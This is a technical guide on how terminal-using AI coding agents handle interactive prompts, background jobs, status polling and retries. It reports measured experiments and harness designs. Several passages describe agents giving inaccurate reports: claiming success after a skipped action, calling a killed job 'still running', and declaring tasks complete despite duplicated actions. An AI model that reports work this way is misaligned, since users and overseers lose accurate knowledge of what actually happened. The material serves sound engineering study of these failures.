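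The operating system has the necessary information. A program that needs data makes a system call, a request to the operating system, and names the sources it will accept data from. Each source has a number called a descriptor. Every tenth of a second, Receipt examines each thread (a separately running part of a program) that belongs to the command. It treats thread t as possibly waiting for an answer if three conditions hold:

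```
s(t) is a call that waits for data, such as read or poll
D(t) ∩ C is not empty
D(t) ∩ F is empty
```

Here s(t) is the thread's current system call and D(t) is the set of descriptors the thread is waiting on. C contains the inputs Receipt controls (the command's pipe or terminal), and F contains sources another party could write to, such as a network connection. The second condition requires the thread to be waiting on an input the agent could use. The third excludes a program that may be waiting for a server instead.

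Receipt confirms the wait if the conditions hold for one second and, in that time, the command prints nothing and the thread uses almost no processor time. If the program is reading from a terminal, the terminal's settings also show what kind of answer the program needs. For example, a password prompt turns off the display of typed characters, and a full-screen menu uses a separate screen.

The harness then gives the model a short report with the program's name, its last line of output (probably the question) and whether Receipt has stopped the program. It includes a warning that anything the command did before the question has not been checked. The model can run the command again with an answer, choose a different flag or give up.

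Receipt detected 85.0 percent of 120 commands that wait for an answer at a Linux terminal, typically after 1.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms on 119 other commands, which included long computations and network waits. Of the 18 misses, 15 were commands that didn't wait when Receipt launched them. The other three were `npm` commands, which draw a moving symbol while waiting and so never stop producing output.

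The rule about network connections probably leaves a larger gap for administrators. When an agent runs a command on another machine through `ssh`, the local `ssh` program waits for both the keyboard and the network, so a question from the remote machine would fail the third condition. In the work sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, 13.8 percent of the main agents' shell commands involved remote hosts.

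### Input, interruption and report in a fixed order

In a persistent terminal, the harness may type the next keystrokes at the same moment as Receipt tries to stop a waiting program. If the program ends first, keystrokes meant as an answer could reach the shell and run as a command. Receipt uses a lock so that only one of the two actions can happen at a time, and it follows a fixed order:

1. **Input:** Before delivering a keystroke, Receipt checks that the model has read all earlier reports and has seen the question of any waiting program. If it hasn't seen the question, Receipt holds the keystroke and shows both to the model.
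2. **Interruption:** Receipt stops a waiting program only when the current batch contains no more keystrokes. It checks the system call again immediately beforehand, in case the program has continued or ended.
3. **Report:** After an interruption, later keystrokes can't reach the shell until the model has read the report.

If a program shows a second prompt right after the model answers the first, Receipt reports the new prompt and leaves the program running. It also holds back an answer once if its form looks wrong for the prompt, such as a shell command typed where a passphrase is expected.

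In the database task, Receipt held the queued `cd ..` and showed it to the model with the question, and the model answered `n`. In Terminus 2, with one run per task, the same model solved 17 of the 25 trap tasks without Receipt and all 25 with it, and false successes fell from three to none.

Yang and colleagues checked the order with model checkers, programs that try every possible sequence of events in a simplified version of the system. The checkers found forbidden sequences only when the researchers removed the rules. The simplified version treats the last check and the interruption as a single step, so it doesn't cover a program that exits in the tiny gap between them.

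### Simpler ways to detect the problem

A harness could look for a question in the output, limit how long a command can run without printing anything, or check the trajectory afterward. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had 45 trap runs in each condition.

| Method | Tasks solved | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 33 | 6 |
| Closed input, with an instruction to verify the result | 35 | 5 |
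| Plain terminal | 40 | 2 |
| Terminal with a text hint | 41 | 2 |
| Outcome monitor | 30 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's process inspector | 35 | 3 |
| Receipt | 40 | 1 |

The text hint adds a message if the output looks like a question at the 30-second limit. This model solved one more task with the text hint than with Receipt, but its median run took 109 seconds with the hint and 51 with Receipt. Receipt led to more solved tasks than a terminal only with some of the other models, especially Llama-3.1-70B, which solved 29 tasks at the terminal and 40 with Receipt.

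A watchdog, which ends any command that has printed nothing for a set time, is even simpler. With a one-second limit, it reacted as quickly as Receipt but also ended 82 of the 119 commands that were not waiting for input. A longer limit ends fewer of these commands but takes longer to react to the ones that are waiting.

DeepSeek's inspector also examines the running process, but only for waits on standard input, so it misses programs that read a password directly from the terminal. The outcome monitor follows *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), which compares each result with rules learned from earlier successful runs and adds a warning if the result doesn't fit. In the paper's tests on tool-using agents with artificially corrupted results, this raised completion from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. The method suits shell commands less well, because a skipped deletion and a successful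 one may both print nothing and return 0. Across the five models, the warnings appeared in 68 of the 225 trap runs and in 57 of the 225 runs without a question.

Checking the trajectory after the run has the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained a text classifier of the kind Advani had used successfully on customer-service conversations. Limited to flagging a tenth of the runs, it caught 6 of the 34 false successes under closed input, compared with the three or four that picking runs at random would have caught.

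The main weakness of all these comparisons is their models, which date from 2024 and January 2025 and, in the main comparison, have between 7 and 72 billion parameters. A current model may add the right flag from the start or recognize an unanswered `[y/N]` more reliably, which would leave less for Receipt to correct. Fifteen pairs of tasks is also a small sample. Measured per task, Receipt lowered the rate of false successes by 11.1 percentage points compared with closed input, with a 95 percent interval from 3.1 to 20.9.

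The same group wrote both the tasks and the repair, but it froze the detector before writing the last ten pairs, and Receipt solved all ten in Terminus 2. Since October 2026 the detector has also run in a commercial agent, where it takes about half a millisecond or less per shell call. The published figures from that deployment cover speed, not whether users' tasks went better.

### Preventing the question

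Most common commands can run without asking. Some flags give consent, while others supply the missing information in advance.

| Command | Question | Way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| `apt-get install` | Whether to continue | `-y` |
| `rm -i` | Whether to delete each file | `rm -f` |
| `docker system prune` | Whether to continue | `-f` |
| `ssh-keygen` | The passphrase | `-N`, followed by the passphrase |
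| `git commit` | A message, in an editor | `-m`, followed by the message |

Package upgrades need more than `-y`. The Debian Handbook's *Automatic Upgrades* identifies four sources of questions: the package manager APT, `dpkg`, the configuration system debconf, and scripts inside individual packages. The `-y` flag covers only the first. Adapted to the nginx example, the handbook's solution looks like this:

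```
DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive apt-get -y \
  -o Dpkg::Options::="--force-confdef" \
  -o Dpkg::Options::="--force-confold" \
  install nginx < /dev/null
```

The `DEBIAN_FRONTEND` setting turns off debconf's questions, and the two `--force` options make `dpkg` use its default if there is one and otherwise keep the existing configuration file. `< /dev/null` closes the input for any script that still prompts for an answer, though the handbook warns that this redirection isn't fully reliable.

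The settings also have to reach the program. None of the eight harnesses sets `DEBIAN_FRONTEND` automatically. In Claude Code, an environment variable that the model sets in one command is gone in the next, so a separate `export DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive` has no effect on a later installation. `sudo` also normally discards such variables unless they come after it on the command line. Aliases can add prompts. Claude Code loads the user's aliases at the start of a session, so on a machine that defines `rm` as `rm -i`, a model that types plain `rm` can get a false return whose cause doesn't appear in its command.

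Suppressing a question doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. Debian's *DEBCONF(7)* manual says the noninteractive setting uses the default for every question, much as many programs do when they read end of file. An upgrade that keeps an old configuration file can finish with status 0 even if the new version needs different settings. Claude Code sets `GIT_EDITOR=true`, which replaces the editor with a program that does nothing and reports success. In Yang and colleagues' tests with this setting, `git rebase -i` combined two commits without giving anyone a chance to review the change.

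Flags that skip a confirmation prompt also remove a safeguard. `docker system prune` lists what it will delete before it asks for confirmation, but with `-f` the model has no chance to cancel after reading that list. Supplying a passphrase with `ssh-keygen -N` puts it in the model's context and in the trajectory.

Some questions are hard to anticipate. Yang and colleagues tested whether software could predict from a command's text and some help text that the command would wait for an answer. Their list of rules identified about a quarter of the waits recorded in Terminal-Bench, but none of those in programs missing from their collection, as a company's own deployment script usually would be. For such cases, a user on Cursor's forum, in *The cursor agent doesn't support "interactive" commands*, recommends wrapping every command in a 60-second limit. This limits the wait, but it would also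 have cut off the four-minute nginx installation from the earlier timing example.

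## Long-running jobs, background processes and repeated status checks

A 60-second time limit stops a command that is stuck waiting for input, but it also stops a healthy backup or large file copy that needs longer. An agent can avoid the limit by starting the job in the background, so that the tool call returns while the job continues. The agent then has to find out when the job has finished and whether it worked, which takes extra turns and sometimes goes wrong.

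### Why agents move work to the background

Web servers and other services never exit, so a foreground call to one always reaches the time limit. Other commands, such as installations, finish but are slow. The agent prompt in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) tells the model to run commands that may never end in the background, with their output sent to a file, and to request a longer time limit for slow ones. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) detects servers without relying on the model. It compares each command with 16 patterns typical of servers and runs any match in the background.

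An agent can also use the waiting time for other work. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote software that analyzes videos of fruit flies. Some steps involved training a neural network, which could take hours. Twelve runs covered the whole analysis. In the six that used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent started a long job and wrote another part of the program while the job ran. In the six that used Codex with GPT-5.4, the agent did the long steps one at a time in the foreground.

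Working ahead is risky when the next step depends on the unfinished one. If an agent writes `site.conf` while nginx is still installing, the directory for the file may not exist yet. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle delayed tool results, using 712 combinations of two or three independent tasks. The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed 38 percent of the combinations when it also had to follow the reference sequence of calls, and 65 percent when only the end state counted. Typical errors were continuing a task before the necessary result had arrived, neglecting one of the tasks and confusing the tools. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the errors are more informative than the scores. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) shifts some of this work from the model to a program that tracks unfinished calls and their dependencies.

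### Four ways to start a background job

Suppose an agent has to copy `/srv` to a backup disk, which takes 20 minutes. It could start the copy with any of these lines:

```
rsync -a /srv/ /backup/srv/ > /tmp/copy.log 2>&1 &
nohup rsync -a /srv/ /backup/srv/ > /tmp/copy.log 2>&1 &
systemd-run --unit=copy --remain-after-exit rsync -a /srv/ /backup/srv/
```

The first line uses an ampersand, as turn 7 of the longer nginx route did, so an exit status of 0 again confirms only that the copy started. Redirecting output to a log file keeps the copy from holding the tool call's output channel open, which matters because some harnesses wait until that channel closes.

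If the terminal closes, the system may send the job a hangup signal, which ends most programs. `nohup` in the second line makes the program ignore that signal. It does not protect the job from a harness that kills every process it has started, or from a container shutdown.

Neither of the first two lines keeps the copy's own exit status. The shell has a command, `wait`, that pauses until a background job ends and then reports its status, but it works only in the shell that started the job. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, according to Anthropic, so a later tool call can't use `wait` on an earlier job. The agent can save the status in a file instead:

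```
rm -f /tmp/copy.status
nohup sh -c 'rsync -a /srv/ /backup/srv/; echo $? > /tmp/copy.status' \
  > /tmp/copy.log 2>&1 &
```

The `rm` line prevents a later check from reading the result of a previous attempt.

With `systemd-run`, the service manager starts the copy, records its exit status and keeps its output in the system log. The job has a name, so in any later turn the agent can check it with `systemctl status copy` or stop it, without affecting other jobs, with `systemctl stop copy`. A job started this way doesn't restart after a reboot, so a permanent service such as nginx should use its own service file and `systemctl enable`. Many containers don't run systemd, so these commands won't work in them.

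The fourth way is to use the harness's own background mode. In Claude Code, the model sets an option on the tool call, and the harness runs the command in the background while the model continues. Whether the job survives then depends on the harness's rules.

### Which jobs survive

Yang and colleagues tested those rules with a program that logged a heartbeat every two seconds, so they could tell from the log, rather than the agent's report, when the program ended. They ran it in Claude Code on Windows, from both the main agent and a sub-agent, which the main agent starts to do part of the work.

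| Started by | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Harness background mode | Ran to the end |
| Main agent | Foreground, beyond the time limit | Moved to the background, ran to the end |
| Main agent | Shell background | Ran to the end |
| Sub-agent | Harness background mode | Ended after 2–6 s of 150 s |
| Sub-agent | `nohup` or `&` | Ran to the end |

The main agent received a notice in the first two cases, but not for its own shell background job or when the harness killed the sub-agent's job. So the mode that works best for the main agent was the only one that failed for a sub-agent. A main agent that delegates the backup could receive a report that the copy is running and relay it to the user after the copy has stopped.

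This result follows from a rule in Anthropic's documentation. A foreground sub-agent is one that the main agent waits for, and its commands stop when it finishes. Commands started by the main conversation or by a background sub-agent keep running.

In Codex CLI, also on Windows, the harness killed a 100-second foreground program after 10 to 14 seconds, but the agent said it was "still running". A PowerShell background job never started, and the agent reported its state as unknown. Programs that the agent launched as separate processes, including one with `nohup`, kept running after the session ended and finished. The PowerShell results don't apply to a Linux server, but an agent could mistakenly report a dead process as running wherever the harness doesn't report how a command ended.

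Background commands can run indefinitely in a local interactive Claude Code session, but in an unattended session they get 30 minutes by default, or 10 if the user started the run with a single text prompt on the command line. The model can request up to two hours. The 20-minute copy would therefore finish in an interactive test, but Claude Code could stop it halfway when the same prompt runs on a nightly schedule. Claude Code reports the reason to the model, so the model can restart the command with a longer limit. `rsync` would then skip the files it had already copied, but a database export would normally start from the beginning.

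According to Anthropic, when a user resumes an earlier Claude Code session, the harness does not relaunch the background commands that were running when the session ended.

### How agents lose track of a running job

One of Horstmann and colleagues' agents started a training job and found its log file empty. It then ran `ps aux`, which lists processes, and saw 458:00 in the TIME column. The agent concluded that the job had been running for 458 minutes and killed it, but the job was 11 minutes old. The TIME column adds up the time used on every processor core, and this job was using about 43 cores at once. The same line showed that the job was using 4,273 percent of a processor, and dividing 458 minutes by 42.73 gives the true age. The command `ps -o etime= -p 3578` would have printed the elapsed time of process 3578 directly. The researchers found four such cases, in which agents overestimated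 the running time by a factor of 13 to 42 and stopped the work.

In another run, Terminus 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 lost the use of its terminal for 82 minutes. The model had sent more input while a script was still running. It tried to interrupt the script, typed the marker that ends a block of embedded text, signaled the end of input and waited. It noted the problem at step 15 and got the shell prompt back at step 132. Each attempt took another turn with the full context. Shells became temporarily unresponsive in five of the 42 Terminus 2 trials. A harness that opens a new shell for each command avoids this problem because the model can inspect or kill the stuck process from the next call.

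In two of 27 Claude Code trials, the agent also killed its own process, which ended the trial. It had tried to stop a script called `fly_pipeline.py` by killing every process whose command line contained that name. The agent's own command line contained the name because the researchers had passed the task prompt, which mentioned the script, as a command-line argument.

The same could easily happen in the nginx task. If a user starts an agent with the instruction "install nginx" on the command line, `pkill -f nginx` matches the agent as well as the web server. Stopping the service with `systemctl stop nginx` or killing a specific process ID avoids the problem. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* gives the model tools for this. One lists the background jobs with their running times, and another signals a job and its child processes to stop, waits five seconds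 and then kills any that are left.

These failures occurred in long scientific jobs run by models that have since been replaced, and the counts are small, so they don't give a failure rate for server administration in late 2026. But the causes, which were a misleading column, a blocked terminal and an overly broad pattern, can occur on any Linux server.

### Why agents poll

A person who starts a file copy can glance at the terminal now and then. A language model runs only when the harness sends it a request, so it cannot notice between requests that a process has ended. In the basic loop, the harness sends the next request as soon as a tool call returns. A model with nothing else to do must then either declare the task finished or issue another command, and the obvious command is a status check.

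Harnesses that return early make this more common. Codex returns control after 10 seconds by default, so the model needs further calls to collect the output of a longer command. Yang and colleagues counted the calls in public Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs that had ended at a limit, moved to the background or were still running when the harness reported back:

| How the harness runs commands | Calls not finished | Trials with at least one |
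|---|---|---|
| Terminal multiplexer (as in Terminus 2) | 6.0% | 56.1% |
| Pseudo-terminal | 6.6% | 40.2% |
| Persistent shell session | 2.3% | 21.8% |
| Pipes | 0.7% | 8.5% |

Part of the difference comes from the harness design, because a multiplexer harness reports after a delay that the model chooses. The submissions also used different models. Still, more than half of the trials in the first group included at least one command that the model had to return to.

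The same researchers examined the logs of six developers who build and run a commercial document-review product with Claude Code and Codex. The harness ended 81 of the 52,953 shell calls at a time limit. Two annotators independently classified the causes and agreed that in 27 of the 81 cases the agent had written a loop to wait for other work to finish, such as a build, an automated test pipeline or a background job expected to write a file. A further 2,910 commands, equal to about 5.5 percent of the shell calls, only checked whether a process was alive.

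The 2,910 status checks matter more for cost than the 27 waiting loops that ran out of time. A waiting loop inside the shell uses one turn however many times it checks, while each separate status command takes a tool call and usually a turn. The 27 cases don't include loops that finished in time. The counts come from one company, and some of the 2,910 checks were probably useful.

### What the checks cost

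Assume that the model's context holds 40,000 tokens when the 20-minute copy starts, and that the model checks every 30 seconds. Each check adds 200 tokens to the context. The input over 40 checks, including the re-read history, is:

```
40 × 40,000 + 200 × (40 × 39) / 2 = 1,756,000 tokens
```

If the harness calls the model once, when the copy ends, instead of having it poll, the model reads about 40,000 tokens. Without caching, polling costs 44 times as much.

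Caching changes the comparison. The table uses the same Claude Opus 5.5 prices as the nginx cost comparison. It assumes the context is in the cache when the copy starts and excludes the price of the model's replies.

| Schedule | Model calls | Input, no caching | Input, five-minute cache | Longest delay in noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 40 | $7.02 | $0.39 | 30 seconds |
| Every 4.5 minutes | 5 | $0.81 | $0.04 | 4.5 minutes |
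| Every 6 minutes | 4 | $0.64 | $0.81 | 6 minutes |
| One wake-up at the end | 1 | $0.16 | $0.20 | None |

With caching, 40 checks cost only about twice as much as one wake-up, because frequent requests keep the cache from expiring, whereas it has already expired by the time of a single wake-up. Checking every four and a half minutes is the cheapest option, and checking every six minutes is the worst because the provider has to process the whole context again each time.

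OpenAI's default cache lasts longer and would outlast the copy, so a single wake-up would again be much cheaper than polling. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the wake-up would cost 1.6 cents, while rereading the context for 40 checks would cost about 70 cents. On any model, polling also adds the cost of the replies. If the model writes 100 tokens per check, 40 checks add 8 cents on Opus 5.5. The checks also leave 8,000 tokens in the context, which the model rereads in every later turn of the task.

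Over longer waits, the agent's growing history accounts for most of the tokens it uses. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports a pilot of 400 runs with simulated time, in which one agent checked a job every 15 minutes and kept its whole history. It used 273 tokens for a 10-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour job. An agent that saw only the current status at each check used 11,881 tokens over 24 hours. A notification system that woke the agent when the job ended used about 920 tokens regardless of the job's length. Polling therefore used fewer tokens for the 10-minute job than the notification system, which needed three model calls per task. The contexts in this pilot were tiny, so an ordinary agent would use many more tokens.

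### Waiting inside one call

The simplest remedy is to run the job in the foreground with a high enough time limit. The command's exit status then arrives with the result, and the model doesn't have to keep track of the job. Claude Code's ten-minute maximum is enough for most package installations and restarts.

Harness builders can make the command tool wait longer before it returns to the model. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes a system that reviews an agent's work and revises its harness. In one case, the agent was building and timing a large program, and the command tool kept returning before the build had finished. Each time, the model had to process its context just to ask for more waiting. The revised tool keeps checking the command internally, which uses no tokens, and the model asks for another wait only if the command is still running when the longer wait ends.

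A long blocking call prevents the agent from doing other work, and the connection between harness and tool may drop before the call finishes. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, a tool call stays open until it returns, and the client may time out first, according to *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026). The standard offers progress messages and, experimentally, tasks that return a reference immediately and deliver the result later. If a server supports neither, the paper recommends returning a job number and providing a second tool to check the job's status, which means the agent has to poll again.

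### Letting the harness wake the model

With a completion notice, the harness watches the process and sends the model a new request when the process ends. However, common model interfaces require a result for every tool call before the conversation can continue. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) solves this with an interim result stating that the work is still under way. The tool keeps running in the background, and the harness delivers the outcome later. This requires no changes to the tool, and the model doesn't have to decide how often to check the job, as it would with separate tools for submitting and checking.

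*Sema Code* (2026) applies the same idea to commands that run longer than expected. When a command reaches its time limit, the harness hands the running process and its output files to a background manager instead of killing the process. When the process ends, the model is prompted to examine the result.

A completion notice arrives only when a job ends. To report events while a job is running, Anthropic (2026) added a tool called Monitor to Claude Code in April 2026, as an alternative to a "sleep loop holding the turn open". The model writes a small script that runs in the background, and each line the script prints reaches the model as a new message. The script might follow a log file and print only the errors, or check a remote test pipeline and print a line when its status changes. It can check every few seconds without using tokens, because the model runs only when a line appears.

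Each watch has a deadline, five minutes by default and at most 30, or at most ten in an unattended run from a single prompt. At the deadline the model gets one notice and can start the watch again. For the 20-minute copy, a watch with the default deadline would wake the model about every five minutes, so the ordinary completion notice is better.

A script that watches a job must also detect failure. If it prints a line only when the log contains "finished", a crashed job looks the same as a slow one until the deadline. For the copy, the script could wait for `/tmp/copy.status` and print its contents, which would report an error as well as a success. This would not detect a power failure or a killed shell, so the script still needs a deadline.

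### Spacing out the checks

When the model has to check the job itself, it can lengthen the interval after each check. Doubling from 30 seconds puts the checks at 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 7.5, 15.5 and 31.5 minutes. The 20-minute copy then takes six calls, instead of 40 with a check every 30 seconds, but the last check comes 11.5 minutes after the copy ends. Capping the interval at four and a half minutes takes seven calls, reduces the delay to one minute, and keeps the five-minute cache from expiring.

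Claude Code's `/loop` command runs a prompt repeatedly. If the user gives no interval, the model sets a delay of between one minute and one hour after each check, and the harness prints the delay and the reason for it. If the model neither sets the next check nor ends the loop, the harness runs it once more after about 20 minutes. Both these self-paced loops and checks on a fixed schedule expire after seven days.

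Cache expiry also affects these schedules. For a task that runs every five minutes, Claude Code starts each run 15 seconds early, before the cache expires. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reprints the instructions for the tool that sets the delay in self-paced loops. In one example, the instructions recommend two waits of about 270 seconds. They also describe polling as "wasted" for background work that the harness already tracks.

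Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* introduced SentinelStep, which varies the time between checks and keeps the agent's context from growing. The system estimates an interval from the task and adjusts it as it makes more checks. It saves the agent's state after the first check and starts every later check from that state. In tests on simulated websites, SentinelStep made little difference to tasks of 30 seconds or one minute. It raised the success rate from 5.6 to 33.3 percent for one-hour tasks and from 5.6 to 38.9 percent for two-hour tasks, so most of these long tasks still failed. These percentages match one, six and seven successes in 18 runs, so they may come from few trials.

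*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, separates cost from success more clearly. It has 100 monitoring tasks on ten simulated websites, such as applying for a job when a suitable advertisement appears. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, which tests whether agents report it falsely. One version of the agent could only sleep for a chosen time and then check again. The other had a tool that detected changes in the page and returned when a condition seemed to hold. With GPT-5.4 and tasks lengthened to 40 minutes, the sleeping agent cost $4.65 and completed 56 percent of tasks, while the agent with the tool cost $0.48 and completed 69 percent.

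Web pages are harder to monitor than processes because the program has to determine whether a change is the relevant one. On a server, the end of a process or a line in a log is usually unambiguous, so a simple script should do at least as well as the page-watching tool did.

### When polling is the right choice

Some events send no notice that a harness could receive. A hosting company's interface may offer only a status page for a new server, and a changed internet address takes an unpredictable time to reach other networks. Rebooting a remote machine breaks the connection that would have carried the notice. In these cases the agent has to check repeatedly, unless the other system can send messages. Claude Code can receive such messages through a feature called Channels, for example when a test pipeline reports that it has failed.

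Services are another case, even on the local machine. A completion notice for nginx would arrive only if the server stopped. What the agent needs to know is whether the server has started answering requests, and it can find out by asking for the page. In the longer nginx route, the agent did this in two separate turns with a guessed `sleep` in each. One command can do the same:

```
timeout 60 sh -c \
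  'until curl -fs http://localhost:8080/ > /dev/null; do sleep 1; done'
```

It returns 0 as soon as the page loads and 124 if a minute passes without success. The command needs its own time limit because otherwise the loop runs until it reaches the harness's limit, as in the 27 production cases. A loop that makes 60 attempts with `sleep 1` after each failure ends with a successful `sleep`, so the agent's own command produces a false return of 0 if the page never loads.

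In the nginx example, the manually started server had already crashed, so this command would have waited the full minute. Starting nginx through systemd lets the loop detect such a failure easily by also running `systemctl is-failed --quiet nginx` and stopping as soon as that command returns 0.

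## Errors, retries and recovery

An agent's simplest response to a failed command is to run it again. This may work if a download timed out, but not if a package name is misspelled. Rerunning a command can also do damage if the first attempt took effect despite appearing to fail.

### What a retry can change

A passing fault clears without anyone fixing it. A lasting fault remains until somebody changes something. After an ambiguous failure, the agent doesn't know whether the command did its work. All three can occur in the nginx task:

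| What happens | Type of failure | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic update holds the package lock | Passing | Wait and repeat |
| The nginx download times out | Passing | Wait and repeat |
| `apt-get install ngnix` finds no such package | Lasting | Correct the name |
| The agent may not write to `/etc/nginx` | Lasting | Obtain the permission or stop |
| The connection to the server drops during the installation | Ambiguous | Find out what the installer did |

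The error message doesn't always show the type of error. In turn 3 of the longer nginx route, `apt-get` failed because process 2114 held the package lock. Such a lock is often held by an automatic update and clears within minutes. Here the agent's own stalled installer held it, so waiting would not have helped, and looking up the process was worth a turn.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that misread a lasting fault. It had to create the directory `/srv/shared`, and its first command failed with `sudo: not found`. It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else. But the shell runs the part after `&&` only if the first part succeeds, so the second message showed that `mkdir` had worked and that the agent only needed to leave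 out `sudo`.

More informative errors can prevent pointless retries. In an experiment in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a guard program blocked changes that had become unsafe because the underlying data had changed. Agents that were told only that the version was different retried after 48.2 percent of blocks. The rate fell to 5.2 percent when the notice described the block as a failed precondition and included the current state, and to 1.6 percent when it also identified the condition that had failed.

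### The arithmetic of trying again

Let p be the probability that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k, so:

```
P(success within k tries) = 1 - (1-p)^k
```

Repeated tries of one command are rarely independent, because they share the same machine, network and command text. Suppose the fault is a lasting one with probability q, and that otherwise each try succeeds with probability s. Then:

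```
P(success within k tries) = (1-q) * (1 - (1-s)^k)
```

This cannot exceed 1−q. The table compares two cases in which the first try succeeds half the time. In the shared-cause case, q is 0.4 and s is 5/6.

| Tries | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 59.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 60.0% |

Each failure is also evidence about the cause. In the shared-cause case, the first failure raises the probability of a lasting fault from 40 to 80 percent, and the second raises it to 96 percent. A third try then has only about a 3 percent chance of success, so the agent should look for the cause instead.

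### Delays, limits and stopping rules

A pause between tries gives a passing fault time to clear. As with status checks, the pause can double each time, which engineers call exponential backoff. Programs often add a small random amount so that many machines don't all retry at the same moment. If the first pause lasts d seconds, k tries involve d(2^(k−1) − 1) seconds of waiting. This command makes up to four tries and waits at most 35 seconds between them:

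```
sh -c 'for delay in 0 5 10 20; do
  sleep "$delay"
  apt-get install -y nginx && exit 0
done
exit 1'
```

The whole loop takes one turn. It can't distinguish a network problem from a misspelled name, but with the limit a misspelling wastes only about half a minute. If the package database is locked, the `apt-get` option `-o DPkg::Lock::Timeout=60` makes it wait up to a minute for the lock.

Automatic retries are risky when a failure is ambiguous, because the action may already have gone through. A retry could then repeat a payment, for example, however long the delay before it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. In one condition, a program between the agent and the services retried timeouts and server errors up to three times with growing delays, without telling the model. The share of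 runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

The evidence supports a soft limit on the agent's own repair attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and they recommend capping the effort. A strict cap at five steps would cut off up to half of the successful recoveries, so it makes more sense for the agent to reconsider its diagnosis at that point than to give up.

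### Repeating a command that may already have worked

Suppose the agent raises nginx's upload limit by appending a line to its configuration:

```
echo 'client_max_body_size 20m;' >> /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
```

The connection drops before the exit status arrives, and the agent runs the command again. If the first try had worked, the file now contains the line twice, which nginx treats as an error. The running server keeps its old settings, but the next restart fails and takes the site down. A state check before the append prevents this:

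```
grep -qxF 'client_max_body_size 20m;' /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf ||
  echo 'client_max_body_size 20m;' >> /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
```

`grep` returns 0 if the exact line is already in the file, and the shell then skips the append. The combined command is idempotent, so the agent can repeat it freely.

A repeated `useradd` just fails, but a script that adds a user to a web application's database may create a second account unless the database requires unique names. Searching for the name first avoids the duplicate.

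Database migrations, scripts that change a database's structure or contents, can do more harm. If a migration raises every price by 10 percent, running it twice raises prices by 21 percent. Migration tools commonly record completed migrations and skip them on later runs. An agent that writes its own script can do the same, ideally by recording the migration in the same transaction as the price change, so that the database saves either both or neither.

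### When a check comes too early

Checking the system's state before a retry is reliable only if the first attempt has ended. In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually checked whether a timed-out request had taken effect before repeating it. When it already had, they duplicated it in only 0.5 percent of runs, compared with 18 percent for two weaker models. When the request instead took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the early check often found nothing, and the six strongest models created duplicates in 56 percent of runs. Across the study, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that contained a duplicate.

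Li proves that checking whether a request has taken effect before repeating it can't guarantee that a task is completed exactly once, unless the delay before a request takes effect has a known upper limit. Until a late request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from one that never will. An agent that always completes the task must therefore repeat the request at some point, in case the original never takes effect. If the original is delayed long enough, it takes effect after the repeat and duplicates it.

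When all delays were 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking completed the action exactly once in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a program that waited an hour did so in only 84 percent.

Idempotency keys work better. The client attaches a unique key to a request, and the service carries out the request with that key at most once. When Li's simulated services accepted keys for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat, agents used them in 98 percent of runs without any other prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

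Under the rule in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds nothing may not prove either of these. Models don't always apply the rule correctly. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly 39 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no errors with either label.

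An agent working on a Linux server usually has better evidence of what happened than a client of a remote service. If the connection drops during the nginx installation, `pgrep -a apt-get` shows whether the installer is still running, and `dpkg -s nginx` shows whether the package is installed, absent or half configured. A job name can also block a duplicate, much as a key would. While the unit from `systemd-run --unit=copy` is still loaded, a second attempt to start a job under that name fails. Li's problem remains when a command requests an action from another company's service, such as creating a new server.

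### Agents under injected faults

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their MCP tools to cause failures deliberately. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. The shares in the table are the program's probabilities of selecting each fault type, and the last column gives the closest equivalent fault on a server.

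| Fault | Share | Closest shell equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% | Error message and non-zero exit status |
| Incorrect output | 13.7% | Outdated status information |
| No response | 8.2% | A command that hangs |
| Output of the wrong type | 4.0% | A login page where a script expects data |
| Delayed response | 1.5% | A slow package server |
| Minor mistake in the output | 1.4% | No common equivalent |

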